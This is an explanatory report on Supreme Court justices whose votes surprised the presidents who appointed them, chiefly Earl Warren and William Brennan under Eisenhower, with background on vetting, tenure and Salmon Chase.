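# Supreme Court justices who surprised the presidents who appointed them

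## How presidents choose justices and what counts as a surprise

Presidents appoint the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court as seats fall vacant, and most justices serve until they die or retire. Presidents usually pick people they think will vote the way they would like, but some have been badly wrong. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, appointed Earl Warren in 1953 and William Brennan in 1956, and the two went on to lead the most liberal Court of the twentieth century. Richard Nixon, who had campaigned against that Court, appointed Harry Blackmun in 1970. Three years later Blackmun wrote the opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, which established a constitutional right to abortion. George H. W. Bush appointed David Souter in 1990, and Souter voted with the Court's liberals for most of his nineteen years there.

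Justices may have surprised the presidents who appointed them for different reasons. People tend to say that a hidden liberal got through careful vetting, but this is doubtful as a general explanation because Eisenhower's advisers did not vet Warren or Brennan very carefully.

### Nomination and confirmation

The Constitution describes the procedure in only a few words. The president nominates a candidate, and the Senate confirms or rejects the choice, now by a simple majority. Before the Senate votes, its Judiciary Committee investigates the nominee and holds hearings. Almost all nominees since 1946 have had public hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominations, 1789 to 2022*, and most recent hearings have lasted four days or more.

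When the Senate is in recess, a president can also appoint a justice who starts deciding cases before senators have voted on the appointment. It expires at the end of the Senate's next session unless they confirm the justice before then. Eisenhower appointed Warren, Brennan and Potter Stewart this way. Stewart's appointment, in 1958, is the Court's most recent recess appointment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Appointment Process* (2026).

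Presidents consider more than ideology when they choose a justice. Epstein and Segal (2009), in *Nominating Federal Judges and Justices*, distinguish policy goals from partisan and electoral ones and give many examples of the latter. Nixon wanted a southerner on the Court to help his 1972 re-election. Ronald Reagan had committed himself to naming a woman, and chose Sandra Day O'Connor. Still, nearly every president uses party as a rough filter. Since 1869, only about 10 percent of appointments to the federal bench have gone to people outside the president's party.

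### Tenure "during good Behaviour"

Justices hold office "during good Behaviour". The phrase comes from English law, where Parliament used it in 1701 to stop kings from dismissing judges at will. Judges in the American colonies had no such protection, and the Declaration of Independence lists this among the grievances against George III. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, John Dickinson of Delaware moved to let the executive remove a judge whenever both houses of Congress asked for it, but he lost by seven votes to one.

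A president cannot remove a justice. Removal requires impeachment by the House of Representatives and conviction by two-thirds of the Senate. *The Good Behavior Clause*, an essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, counts fifteen federal judges whom the House has impeached and eight whom the Senate has removed. Most of the eight were accused of crimes, and none sat on the Supreme Court.

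Samuel Chase (not Salmon Chase, whom Abraham Lincoln appointed sixty years later) is the only justice the House has impeached. He was a fierce Federalist who kept airing his politics from the bench after Thomas Jefferson's Republicans took Congress. The House impeached him in 1804 for his handling of two politically sensitive trials and for partisan speechmaking. Republicans held 25 of the 34 Senate seats, enough to convict him without Federalist votes. But at least six Republicans voted not guilty on every article, according to the U.S. Senate's *Impeachment Trial of Justice Samuel Chase, 1804-05*, and a majority voted to convict on only three of the eight articles. Two centuries later, Chief Justice William Rehnquist read the acquittal as a precedent that judges should not be impeached for their rulings. A president who dislikes the votes of a justice he appointed can therefore do little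 more than complain.

The framers meant judges to be independent of the other branches. In *The Federalist 78*, written in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton explained that the executive commands the army and the legislature controls the money, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". This weakness left judges in constant danger of being overawed by the other branches, and Hamilton thought that nothing could do as much for their firmness as permanent office. They would need that firmness because the Constitution forbids Congress to do certain things, and judges have to declare forbidden laws void, sometimes when most voters support them.

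Hamilton then asked who would renew judges' commissions if they served fixed terms. If the president or Congress did, judges would try to please that branch, and if the two shared the power, judges would be afraid of displeasing either. If the people did, judges would chase popularity. He added a less important reason: few people know enough law to do the job well, and a good lawyer would be unlikely to give up a lucrative practice for a temporary post. The Anti-Federalist "Brutus" complained that the Constitution made judges independent of "every power under heaven".

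Both men were describing a system in which a president cannot revise his choice of justice. Many justices serve for 20 to 30 years, and to get what he wants from those years, the president can rely only on what he learns before choosing.

### What a president can find out

The Congressional Research Service describes the modern inquiry as having two parts. The FBI investigates the candidate's private life and finances, while Justice Department officials and White House aides review the candidate's public record of rulings, articles, speeches, legal briefs and offices held. Presidents also hear from senators, party leaders, interest groups and sometimes sitting justices, and near the end they may personally interview the finalists.

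Each of these sources can mislead. Past rulings look like the best evidence, and presidents have come to rely on them. Of the 19 nominees since 1981, 16 were federal appeals judges when chosen, compared with 26 of the 40 since 1945. But appeals judges must follow Supreme Court precedent, so some of their rulings show only that they did so. The Supreme Court can overturn its own precedents, and justices have much more room to act on their personal views. The offices a candidate has held show whom the candidate worked for, which is a weaker guide to the candidate's beliefs. People who recommend candidates have their own aims. Chief Justice Warren Burger kept sending names to the Nixon White House and lobbied against the appointment of a woman, according to Nixon's former counsel John Dean, whose account Epstein and Segal use.

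When presidents since 1975 have filled a vacancy with their first nominee, they have announced the name a median of 14 days after news of the vacancy. Some presidents start reviewing candidates before a seat opens. George W. Bush's lawyers began in 2001, four years before a vacancy, and each young lawyer in the counsel's office wrote a long report on one candidate.

A small piece of mathematics helps in thinking about what all this work buys. Cameron, Kastellec and Mattioli (2019), in *Presidential Selection of Supreme Court Nominees*, treat a nominee's ideology as uncertain. It has an average, *x*, which is the president's best guess, and a variance of 1/*q*, where *q* is the nominee's "policy reliability". They also assume that the president's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between what he wants, *p*, and what he gets. Leaving the other eight justices out of it, the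 expected loss is then

(*p* − *x*)² + 1/*q*

The left-hand term is the loss from the distance between the president's position and the best guess of the nominee's. The right-hand term is the loss from uncertainty about that guess. Suppose *p* is 2. A little-known nominee whose best-guess position is exactly 2 but whose reliability is only 0.25 carries an expected loss of 4. A well-known moderate at 1, with a reliability of 1, carries an expected loss of 2 and is the better choice. In the model, reliability takes effort to secure, and a president who cares little about the Court's policies will not make that effort. He accepts whatever level he gets without it, which Cameron and colleagues liken to a random draw from the pool of possible nominees.

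Nominees refuse to say how they will vote, at least in public, although their answers would reduce the uncertainty. Recent nominees cite the "Ginsburg Rule", named after Ruth Bader Ginsburg's 1993 hearings, and decline to discuss pending cases or issues likely to reach the Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Questioning Judicial Nominees* traces the practice to judicial ethics, due process and the separation of powers. Someone whose case comes before the Court is entitled to a judge who has not already promised the result, and a judge who traded a vote for the job would owe that vote to whoever extracted the promise. How far the ethics rules forbid an answer is disputed, and senators and nominees have argued for decades over whether even a question about an old decision goes too far.

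### Lincoln and Salmon Chase

Lincoln gave the classic statement of the problem in 1864, after he had named Salmon Chase as Chief Justice. George Boutwell, a Massachusetts congressman, told Lincoln he was glad of the choice. Boutwell wrote down Lincoln's reply only much later, so the quotations here are safer to take as the gist of what he said. Lincoln wanted a Chief Justice who would uphold emancipation and the "legal tenders", the paper money that the government had issued to pay for the Civil War. "We cannot ask a man what he will do," he said, adding that anyone who did answer would earn the contempt of those who had asked. "Therefore we must take a man whose opinions are known."

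Chase's opinions seemed as well known as anyone's. *Abraham Lincoln and Salmon P. Chase*, from Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, describes how he had argued for years that the Constitution's guarantee of due process meant it could not be used to justify slavery. His support for paper money seemed even clearer, because he had issued the notes himself as Lincoln's Treasury secretary and his portrait was on the one-dollar bill.

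In 1870 Chase wrote the Court's opinion in *Hepburn v. Griswold*, which held that Congress could not force creditors to accept the notes for debts contracted before the 1862 law. President Ulysses Grant put two new justices on the Court, and in 1871 it reversed itself by five votes to four, with Chase in dissent.

Lincoln foresaw that Chase's desire to be president could cause trouble. He told Boutwell that it would be bad for them both if Chase did not give up the idea, and Chase went on running for president from the bench. But Lincoln was wrong about how Chase would rule on paper money, even though Chase had a public record on the issue.

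### Surprise, drift and four explanations

In this report, a surprise is a gap between how the appointing president expected a justice to vote and how the justice voted, whatever the cause. The expectation is often harder to establish than the votes. Presidents rarely write their forecasts down, and angry remarks they supposedly made years later are poor evidence of what they thought when they made the appointment.

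Ideological drift is a movement of a justice's own voting position to the left or right over the years on the Court. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) use the term this way in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*. The law professor Jack Balkin had coined it in 1990 to describe how an idea's political leaning changes as people use it in new settings. Drift can cause a surprise, but either can happen without the other. A justice whose voting position never shifts can still surprise a president who misjudged him, while one who drifts further in the direction the president wanted does not disappoint him.

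When a justice does surprise a president, there are four questions to ask:

- Did the president choose for reasons other than ideology, and so never have much of a forecast?
- Was the record thin, or did the president's advisers misread it?
- Did the justice change?
- Did the cases or the colleagues around the justice change, so that steady views led to different votes or looked different beside the new neighbours?

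A surprise can have more than one cause, as Salmon Chase's appointment shows. Lincoln had reasons besides policy for choosing him, since Chase was the candidate the public most associated with the office. Lincoln also seems to have misread Chase's record. Chase had told Congress in 1862 that he disliked making anything but coin legal tender, and he went along because there was a war to pay for. Issuing the notes showed what he would do as Treasury secretary in an emergency, not what he thought the Constitution allowed. By 1870, when the Court ruled on the notes, the war was over and circumstances had changed, but it is much less clear whether Chase himself had.

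Blackmun's case presents the same difficulty. He insisted that his views had stayed the same while the Court shifted, but many scholars do not believe him.

Political scientists have two measures that help with such disputes. The first is the ideal point, a number estimated from votes that places a justice on a line from left to right. In Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn's widely used estimates, a higher number means more conservative. Each justice gets a new estimate every term, which makes drift visible, though the method has weaknesses. The second is the median justice, the middle of the nine by ideal point, whose vote tends to decide close cases.

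An editorial score, devised by Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover, rates a nominee's ideology from newspaper editorials written before confirmation. It usually runs from 0 for the most conservative to 1 for the most liberal, the opposite direction to Martin-Quinn scores. Because the editorials predate confirmation, the score is about the closest thing to a standard record of what people expected. But it reflects the views of editorial writers, and a president may have known more than they did or cared about something else.

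## Earl Warren, appointed by Eisenhower in 1953

Earl Warren was governor of California and had never been a judge when Eisenhower made him Chief Justice. Eisenhower had promised him a place on the Court before there was a vacancy. The promise grew out of the 1952 presidential campaign, which Warren began as a rival to Eisenhower for the Republican nomination.

### The promise of a seat

Warren went to the 1952 Republican convention as California's own candidate and controlled its delegates. The main contest was between Eisenhower and Senator Robert Taft of Ohio, and much of it concerned rival groups of delegates from several southern states. California voted for the Fair Play Amendment, a rule change that helped Eisenhower's side win most of the disputed places. But Warren kept his delegates when the convention voted on the nominee, and Minnesota switched its votes to give Eisenhower a majority.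 According to American Heritage's *Ike's Biggest Damn-Fool Mistake* (2024), Warren swung his delegates to Eisenhower at a crucial point and Eisenhower repaid the favour with the promise of a seat, but the claim about the delegates is true at most of the vote on the rules.

Accounts differ on when Eisenhower made the promise. Merrell Small, an aide to Warren, recalled that Eisenhower first raised the idea in a telephone call during the campaign. Carl Cannon, who tells the story in RealClearPublicAffairs (2023), dates the call to about September 15, 1952, but adds that some of Eisenhower's aides said the offer came months later. According to American Heritage, Eisenhower made an informal promise shortly after the election.

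Chief Justice Fred Vinson died suddenly on September 8, 1953. According to most histories, Eisenhower had promised Warren the first vacancy, thinking of an ordinary seat, and Warren held him to the promise even though the vacancy was for chief justice. Attorney General Herbert Brownell flew to California to talk to Warren. The Eisenhower Library lists an "airport conference" and an "investigation of Warren and his views" among the topics of a later interview with Brownell about the appointment. Any investigation was quick, because Eisenhower announced his choice on September 30, 22 days after Vinson's death. The name had already leaked, and according to Time, Eisenhower told 239 reporters that he was confirming something that was "by no means news any more".

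Democrats were at least as pleased with Warren's appointment as Republicans were. The Charlotte News reported that Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat Eisenhower had beaten in 1952, called it "excellent", while some conservative Republicans were said to dislike it. Justice Harold Burton, the only Republican then on the Court, said Warren would make an "admirable Chief Justice". Virginia's two senators would have preferred John Parker, an experienced federal appeals judge.

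Eisenhower used a recess appointment so that Warren could preside when the Court's term opened in October. He sent the formal nomination to the Senate in January 1954, and the Senate confirmed Warren by a unanimous voice vote on March 1. The American Heritage article misdates the appointment to September 30, 1954, seven months after the Senate confirmed Warren. A second version of the text, American Heritage's *1953 50 Years Ago* (2025), has the right year.

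### A prosecutor whom Democrats liked

Warren joined the district attorney's office in Alameda County, which includes Oakland, in 1920. He ran it from 1925 until he became California's attorney general in 1939. Voters elected him governor in 1942 and re-elected him twice. He was the Republican candidate for vice president in 1948.

Much of this record suggested a justice who would side with the police and the government. As attorney general, Warren oversaw California's civil defence, and in 1942 he helped rally support for removing Japanese Americans from their homes. He defended President Franklin Roosevelt's order, under which the army forced more than 100,000 people into camps, most of them American citizens. Cannon notes that appeals courts never reversed a conviction Warren won in the 1930s, and takes this as a sign that he respected defendants' rights. But it may mean only that Warren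 followed the law of the time, which required much less of the police than he would thirty years later.

Warren had shown liberal leanings and independence from his party as governor of California. He proposed compulsory health insurance in 1945, and in 1947 he signed the repeal of state laws that allowed segregated schools. California let candidates enter both parties' primaries, and in 1946 Warren won both nominations for governor. In a 1972 *Oral History Interview* with Jerry Hess of the Truman Library, Warren said that his independence had helped him in California but limited his influence in states with strong party organisations. He also said that he had called the Republican Congress "a liability" at the 1948 convention, where the party nominated him for vice president. President Harry Truman liked to tell Californian crowds that Warren was a Democrat and didn't know it. When the Democrats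 sent Vice President Alben Barkley to campaign for Warren's opponent in 1950, Barkley announced that he would say nothing against Warren.

Warren's views on the Constitution were much harder to find out. He had written no judicial opinions, and as California's attorney general he had argued the state's position, which was not necessarily his own. Lincoln had the same problem when he appointed Salmon Chase.

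### What Eisenhower expected

Eisenhower explained his choice of Warren in his diary on October 8, 1953, eight days after announcing it. A scan of the entry is on The Mossadegh Project's website. Eisenhower thought the Court's prestige had suffered badly and that only people with a national reputation for integrity, legal competence and statesmanship could restore it. He would not consider anyone over 64, which ruled out Parker.

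Eisenhower briefly mentioned ideology, calling Warren "middle-of-the-road in political philosophy" and noting in brackets that this was another qualification he was seeking. He also described Warren as "very deliberate and judicial" in his approach to almost any question. He said nothing about segregation, Communists or criminal suspects.

Eisenhower spent more of the entry denying that he owed Warren anything. He wrote that he would not have considered Thomas Dewey, the governor of New York, because Dewey had supported him for president early on and people would have called the appointment a reward. Warren had kept his delegates until the nomination was settled, so nobody could say the same of his appointment. Eisenhower wrote that he would leave the party and try to organise independents if the Republicans as a body rejected Warren. He did not mention having promised Warren a seat. The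 entry is the best evidence of what Eisenhower expected, because he wrote it before Warren had decided any important cases, but he was also preparing to defend the appointment.

A year later, Eisenhower defended the choice again, to a childhood friend who had implied that it was political. The *Letter from President Eisenhower to E. E. "Swede" Hazlett*, dated October 23, 1954, places more emphasis on ideology. Eisenhower said he could not have done his duty without appointing someone "whose philosophy of government was somewhat along the lines of my own". He wanted justices young enough to outlast a future "New Deal President", who might otherwise fill their seats with "left-wingers".

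Some details had changed by the time of the letter. The age limit was now 62, Warren's age when he was appointed. Eisenhower also described weeks of study that "finally" brought him to Warren, although in his diary he had thought of Warren from the day Vinson died. These changes make the letter weaker evidence of his reasons in 1953, but it is good evidence that he did not yet regret the appointment in October 1954, five months after Warren's opinion striking down school segregation.

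In the last part of the letter, Eisenhower guessed that the Court's "procedure orders", its instructions on how and when schools must desegregate, would "be very moderate and accord a maximum of initiative to local courts". The Court had put these orders off to a later decision. His forecast was good. In May 1955 Warren, again writing for a unanimous Court, set no deadline and left federal trial judges to supervise desegregation "with all deliberate speed". People often misread this part of the letter. The National Archives, for example, introduces it by saying that Eisenhower believed the Warren Court would be "very moderate" on segregation.

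Robert Griffith, the historian who edited *Ike's Letters to a Friend* (1984), wrote that the letter reveals "a stunning misapprehension" of both Warren and the civil-rights issue. That is too harsh a judgment of Eisenhower's guess about the orders. It is a fairer judgment of his claim to share a philosophy with Warren, though he had little to base that claim on in October 1954.

### From *Brown* to *Miranda*

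Warren's most famous decision was in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*, which he announced on May 17, 1954, near the end of his first term. Griffith says that Eisenhower disagreed with the ruling. But Eisenhower's Justice Department had told the Court in December 1953 that the Constitution did not allow segregated public schools. All eight other justices, including conservatives, joined Warren's opinion.

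The justices decided *Brown* unanimously, so the case cannot show whether Warren was to the left or right of his colleagues. Estimates of justices' ideological positions, or ideal points, depend on cases in which they split. Using those cases, Epstein and colleagues found that in his first term Warren was closer to Tom Clark, a Truman appointee at the centre of the Court, than to its most liberal members, William Douglas and Hugo Black. This was roughly what newspaper editors had expected, since before his confirmation they rated Warren almost the same as they later rated the moderate Potter Stewart.

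Warren then moved left very quickly, becoming a consistent liberal by 1955 and remaining one until he retired. In every later term he was significantly more liberal than in his first. The first-term estimate rests on a single year of votes, so his exact starting point is uncertain, but the later cases show how far he moved from Clark.

On June 17, 1957, the Court ruled against the authorities in four cases involving suspected Communists. In one, *Watkins v. United States*, Warren's opinion threw out the conviction of a labour organiser who had refused to name former Communists to a House committee. Only Justice Clark dissented.

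Eisenhower held these cases against Warren. Years later, when Warren asked which of the "Communist cases" he objected to, Eisenhower replied "all of them", according to Warren's memoir. In a hostile column about the memoir, the conservative activist Schlafly complained that Warren had made himself the wise jurist and Eisenhower the petulant layman. She took Eisenhower's side, and noted that an American Bar Association committee had criticised 15 of the Court's Communist rulings in 1957, 20 in 1958 and 24 in 1959.

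But Warren shared responsibility for those rulings with other justices, so anyone who objected to all of the Communist cases was objecting to much of the Court. John Marshall Harlan, whom Eisenhower appointed in 1955 and who became one of the Court's leading conservatives, wrote two of the four opinions of June 17.

In the 1960s Warren wrote two of the Court's most far-reaching opinions. *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) required states to draw legislative districts with roughly equal populations, which took power away from thinly populated rural areas. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) required the police to tell suspects in custody, before questioning them, that they could stay silent and have a lawyer. *Miranda* was decided five to four, with Clark and Stewart among the dissenters. Between them, newspaper ratings and his early votes had once placed Warren close to both men.

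In June 1968 Warren announced that he meant to retire, hoping that President Lyndon Johnson would choose a liberal to replace him. Eisenhower had told Hazlett he wanted younger justices to stop them from timing their retirements this way. Warren's plan failed only because a Senate filibuster led by southern Democrats defeated Johnson's choice, Abe Fortas. Warren stayed another year and left in June 1969, when Nixon was president.

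### Two famous complaints

Writers often quote Eisenhower as calling Warren's appointment "the biggest damn fool mistake I ever made". Griffith's version has "damfool", American Heritage's has "damn-fool" and National Review's has "damned-fool". National Review says he made the remark "years later", but none of the three names anyone who heard it. The quotation as it circulates is therefore hearsay, though Eisenhower may well have said it.

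The other complaint, "I have made two mistakes, and they are both sitting on the Supreme Court," refers to Warren and William Brennan. Virginia Law Weekly's *Ike's Mistake* (2018) says that Eisenhower "purportedly" made the remark, and places it after he left office. Cannon traces it to a private conversation in 1957, more than three years before he left office, with Justice Burton, who had welcomed Warren's appointment in 1953.

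Burton wrote in his diary that Eisenhower "expressed disappointment at the trend of decisions of [the] Chief Justice and Brennan", but the diary does not include the joke. The diary entry is much better evidence than the joke, because Burton wrote it himself and had no obvious reason to invent it. It also helps to date Eisenhower's change of mind. He was still defending Warren in October 1954, and by some point in 1957 he was complaining about him to another justice.

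Eisenhower also wrote about the Warren appointment to his brother Edgar, in a letter that RR Auction's *Dwight D. Eisenhower* reproduces in part. Interviewers were apparently approaching members of the family, and Eisenhower told Edgar that he was free to say exactly how he had felt about the appointment, calling it "one of the cases when you were completely correct". The letter is less quotable than either complaint, but it is the better source because it gives Eisenhower's regret in his own words.

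### Why Warren surprised Eisenhower

Eisenhower seems to have chosen Warren mainly for reasons other than ideology. He wanted to restore the Court's standing, and a popular governor whom Democrats admired suited that purpose. He had also given his word, and Epstein and colleagues describe the nomination as the fulfilment of a campaign promise. They also count it among the appointments that served a president's electoral interests. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's diary, where he insisted that the Court would not become "a political convenience", though presidents are not impartial about their own motives.

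Eisenhower had only a vague forecast of Warren's views. In the terms of the model described earlier, his best guess put Warren close to his own position, and he did little to make that guess more reliable. Warren was the favourite from the start and there were only three weeks to look into his views, so this was not a failure of careful vetting.

In *Ike Balances the Court* (2025), Eisenhower's granddaughter Susan Eisenhower argues that he appointed conservatives, moderates and a liberal because he believed the Court should represent all Americans. This may partly explain his five appointments as a group, but Warren still surprised him. Eisenhower had considered Warren middle-of-the-road and later conceded to Edgar that the appointment was wrong.

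Warren's record could also be read differently. Edgar and some conservative Republicans objected to him, and Truman's joke had been going around California for years. But newspapers shared Eisenhower's view that Warren was a moderate. Warren had earned that label as governor, on issues such as schools, water and health insurance. Those issues gave no indication of how he would rule on what the police may do to a suspect or what Congress may ask a Communist. His years as a prosecutor were the obvious evidence on those questions, but they were misleading.

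Warren's votes changed, but it is harder to say whether his outlook did. He had settled into his new position by 1955, which is too quick for a gradual change. He may have been learning the job in his first term, or deciding for the first time what he thought about questions that governors don't have to answer.

Some people think guilt influenced Warren's rulings, but his published regret is weak evidence of what moved him in 1955. It appeared in his memoir, which came out in 1977, three years after his death. He wrote that he was "conscience-stricken" whenever he thought of the Japanese American children whom the government had taken from their homes. Lawyers for Fred Korematsu, who had challenged the removal in the Supreme Court and lost, saw Warren's later rulings for people accused of crimes as something like atonement. Schlafly, who hated the rulings, suspected much the same about the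 Communist cases.

New colleagues cannot explain the shift either. Brennan, his closest ally, joined the Court in 1956, when Warren was already a steady liberal vote. Warren's votes did count for more after Arthur Goldberg arrived in 1962 and gave the liberals their first reliable fifth vote. *Reynolds* and *Miranda* both came after that. Those decisions probably deepened Eisenhower's regret, but he had complained to Burton at least five years before Goldberg took his seat.

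## William Brennan, appointed by Eisenhower in 1956

Justice Sherman Minton told Eisenhower in early September 1956, during the president's reelection campaign, that he was about to retire. Minton was a Democrat appointed by Truman and wanted Adlai Stevenson to win the election, but according to *William Brennan and Election Year Nominations* (2020), he apparently left then because he had served the fifteen years as a judge required for a full pension. His retirement let Eisenhower fill a seat a few weeks before the vote, and the president chose another Democrat, William Brennan of the New Jersey Supreme Court.

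### What Eisenhower asked for

Eisenhower privately laid out three requirements, according to *Ike's Mistake Part II* (Fassuliotis, 2018), which relies mainly on Seth Stern and Stephen Wermiel's biography, *Justice Brennan: Liberal Champion* (2010). He wanted a nominee who had served on a lower court, was healthy and under 62, and, if at all possible, was Catholic.

No Catholic had sat on the Court since Frank Murphy died in 1949, and Cardinal Francis Spellman, the archbishop of New York, had asked Eisenhower in 1954 to appoint one. The 1956 election made this more pressing because Republicans were afraid of losing the many Catholics in the Northeast whom Eisenhower had won over in 1952. John F. Kennedy, a Catholic senator from Massachusetts, had nearly become Stevenson's running mate that summer and was campaigning hard for him.

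Eisenhower asked for judicial experience partly because critics had accused Truman of filling the Court with his friends. He was particularly interested in state judges. No president had chosen one since Herbert Hoover appointed Benjamin Cardozo in 1932, and state judges and their allies were lobbying for a seat. Only two federal judges met Eisenhower's requirements.

Accounts differ on whether Eisenhower asked for a Democrat or only allowed one. Justin Driver, reviewing the biography in The New Republic (2011), writes that Eisenhower told Attorney General Herbert Brownell to find someone who was both a Catholic and a Democrat. McDermott (2010), in *Immigrant, union roots shaped Brennan's long tenure*, writes that he asked for a Catholic "even if he was a conservative Democrat". McDermott's version, unlike Driver's, implies that Eisenhower would accept a Democrat but not a liberal one.

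Everyone involved publicly denied that religion or party had influenced the president. The Harvard Crimson's *The Brennan Appointment* (1956) reported the denials and observed that Eisenhower could benefit politically from both Brennan's religion and his party.

### Brownell's search

Brownell first took an interest in Brennan because of a speech about delays in the courts. Brennan gave it on May 22, 1956, as one of the main addresses at a Justice Department conference on the subject, attended by more than 80 judges and lawyers. New Jersey had reorganised its courts after adopting a new constitution in 1947, and Brennan had led the effort, under the state's chief justice, Arthur Vanderbilt, to clear the backlog of cases. Brownell and his deputy, William Rogers, liked the speech and, according to Fassuliotis, sensed "a moderate conservatism" in it.

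For decades people told a story in which Brennan was appointed by mistake. In the story, Vanderbilt was supposed to give the speech but asked Brennan at the last minute to stand in for him. Brennan read out Vanderbilt's notes, so the opinions Brownell admired were actually Vanderbilt's.

Wermiel (1995), in *The Nomination of Justice Brennan*, checked the story against the documents. Brennan's office files held a copy of the speech with his name on it and an instruction to release it to the press at 10 a.m. on May 22. The text matches the printed transcript word for word, apart from an improvised introduction. Brennan had also been giving speeches on court reform around New Jersey for years, so he had little need for anyone else's notes. Wermiel allows that this may not settle the matter entirely. The documents can't show whether the organisers had first invited Vanderbilt, but they make it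 very unlikely that Brennan was reading a speech he had just been handed.

Even if the story were true, it would not have mattered much, because a speech about clearing court backlogs gives little information about how the speaker, or whoever wrote it for him, would interpret the Bill of Rights. Liberals and conservatives can both want trials to start on time. Wermiel says Brennan cared about delay because he thought the law should be fair and compassionate, which is not an especially conservative reason.

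Vanderbilt did recommend Brennan. The Crimson reported in October 1956 that Vanderbilt had written a letter praising him and that people admitted it had helped. Brennan also had friends in the administration, including Rogers, Labor Secretary James Mitchell and Eisenhower's aide Bernard Shanley. Vanderbilt knew Brennan's work better than any of them, but he valued Brennan above all as his lieutenant in court reform, and the two had disagreed in several important cases. A letter praising Brennan as an administrator could be accurate and still leave out what Eisenhower would later dislike.

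Brownell and Rogers vetted Brennan themselves, with two or three others. Brownell later claimed to have read all 400 of Brennan's opinions. If he started when Minton gave notice, he must have read well over a dozen a day while running the Justice Department. The FBI compiled its background report in a day at most. According to McDermott, the vetting team also consulted Brennan's parish priest and was happy with what it found.

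When Brownell called Brennan to Washington at the end of September, Brennan thought it was about a commission on court congestion, according to Driscoll's *The origins of a judicial icon*. Brownell had recommended nobody else. Eisenhower met Brennan and announced the choice the day after the call, a little over five weeks before the election. Cardinal Spellman had lobbied for a Catholic justice, but he was displeased with the choice of Brennan, who was Catholic.

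Nobody knows exactly how much of Brennan's work Brownell read, but the team looked at Brennan's opinions, so they can't have missed his record altogether.

### What his New Jersey record showed

Brennan had been a judge for seven years, the last four of them on the state's highest court. A careful reader of his opinions would have noticed his dissent in *State v. Tune* (1953). John Tune faced a murder charge and a possible death sentence, and the majority refused to let his lawyer inspect Tune's confession before trial. Vanderbilt argued that giving defendants more access to evidence would encourage perjury. Brennan called this an "old hobgoblin" and wrote that it shocked his "sense of justice" to deny the defence a document it would have been entitled to see in a civil case.

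He also protected free speech. In *Adams Theatre Co. v. Keenan* (1953) he wrote that burlesque shows were a form of expression and that officials could rarely suppress them in advance by refusing a theatre a licence. The same year he joined a decision that stopped a Bible society from distributing Bibles through the public schools.

*Mr. Justice Brennan and His Legal Philosophy* (McQuade and Kardos, 1958) lists several opinions that pointed the other way. Brennan upheld a conviction for incest although the defendant had been absent when the jury returned its verdict. He made a mother submit to a blood test in a paternity case. He found that constitutional protection for speech did not cover purely commercial advertising.

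Even a single Brennan opinion could be read in opposite ways. *In re Pillo* (1952) concerned the right against self-incrimination. Wermiel thinks Brennan took a broad view of the right, because he grounded it in New Jersey's common law. But Daniel Berman, writing in The Nation in 1956, complained that Brennan praised the right only to introduce rulings "that cut the heart out of it". Berman was troubled that Brennan thought the Fifth Amendment limited only the federal government, but the Supreme Court had said the same in 1908, and a state judge had to follow it. In 1964, when Brennan was free to decide the question himself, he wrote the opinion in *Malloy v. Hogan* that applied the Fifth Amendment right to the states.

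Wermiel concludes that Brennan was "unmistakably liberal" in New Jersey, and that his friends and local lawyers knew it. Robert Meyner, the state's Democratic governor, said at the time that he suspected Brennan's opinions would "not be quite as 'middle-of-the-road' as some Republicans seem to think". But Life magazine called Brennan's opinions "middle-of-the-road", and U.S. News and World Report concluded that he could not be counted on to join either bloc. An administration official told U.S. News that Brennan had many progressive ideas but his beliefs were very close to Eisenhower's on many issues. Fred Rodell, a liberal law professor at Yale, feared that Brennan would vote with Felix Frankfurter, who thought judges should usually defer to legislatures.

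Newspaper editors seem to have judged Brennan more accurately than the magazines did. His editorial score is 1, the most liberal possible. The score depends on how many paragraphs call a nominee liberal, moderate or conservative, not on how strongly they say it, so Brennan could have scored 1 even if editors expected him to be only mildly liberal.

Stern and Wermiel's biography, as quoted by Fleisher in *The Proud Inventor of Judicial Activism*, says some of Brennan's New Jersey opinions "might have given a conservative Republican pause". Its prologue, as quoted in The New American, a conservative magazine, says nobody could have foreseen that he would become the strongest and most successful liberal in the Court's history. Both can be true, because Brownell could have worked out that Brennan leaned left but could not have known how good he would be at winning over his colleagues.

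### Senator McCarthy's objection

The only senator to oppose Brennan openly was Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin, who had made his name by accusing people of being Communists or protecting them. He cited Brennan's speeches as evidence. On March 17, 1954, Brennan had told the Charitable Irish Society of Boston that some practices of the day were "reminiscent of the Salem witch hunts", according to Flynn's *On This Day in Supreme Court History*.

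Brennan was already deciding cases under a recess appointment when the Senate held his hearing in February 1957. McCarthy was not on the Judiciary Committee but got permission to question him. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hearings on the Nomination of William J. Brennan, Jr* records McCarthy's prediction that Brennan's decisions "are likely to harm our efforts to fight communism". Brennan replied that he could think of no more vital function for Congress than its committees' investigations. McCarthy then asked him several times whether communism was a conspiracy or merely a political party. Brennan declined to say because cases on the subject were before the Court, but he agreed that it was a conspiracy after other senators rephrased the question.

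The Senate confirmed him on March 19 by voice vote, with only McCarthy opposed. In June Brennan wrote the opinion in *Jencks v. United States*, which required the government to let defendants see its witnesses' earlier reports to the FBI or drop the prosecution. Justice Tom Clark protested that this gave criminals a "Roman holiday" in the nation's secrets, and Congress soon passed a law to limit the ruling. Two weeks after *Jencks*, Brennan joined Warren's opinion in *Watkins*, the case of the labour organiser who refused to name former Communists.

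McCarthy therefore predicted Brennan's votes better than Brownell did, though he said similar things about so many people that he was bound to be right about some of them. The Boston speech also alarmed the White House much less than it alarmed McCarthy, because Eisenhower detested him and many moderate Republicans would have agreed with Brennan about witch hunts. *Tune* was a better guide to *Jencks* than the speech was. Both cases were about whether a defendant could see the documents he needed to answer the charges, and Brennan had made his position on that very clear in 1953.

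### Brennan's votes and his influence

Brennan often voted with Warren, Black and Douglas in his first term, but in *Roth v. United States* (1957) he wrote the opinion upholding a conviction for mailing obscene material, and Black and Douglas dissented.

Epstein and colleagues count Brennan among the twelve justices who moved to the left, but he is one of only three justices whose estimated position in his tenth year did not differ significantly from his position in his first. He moved further left later. Eisenhower was already complaining about him to Justice Burton in 1957, so ideological drift cannot explain the president's disappointment.

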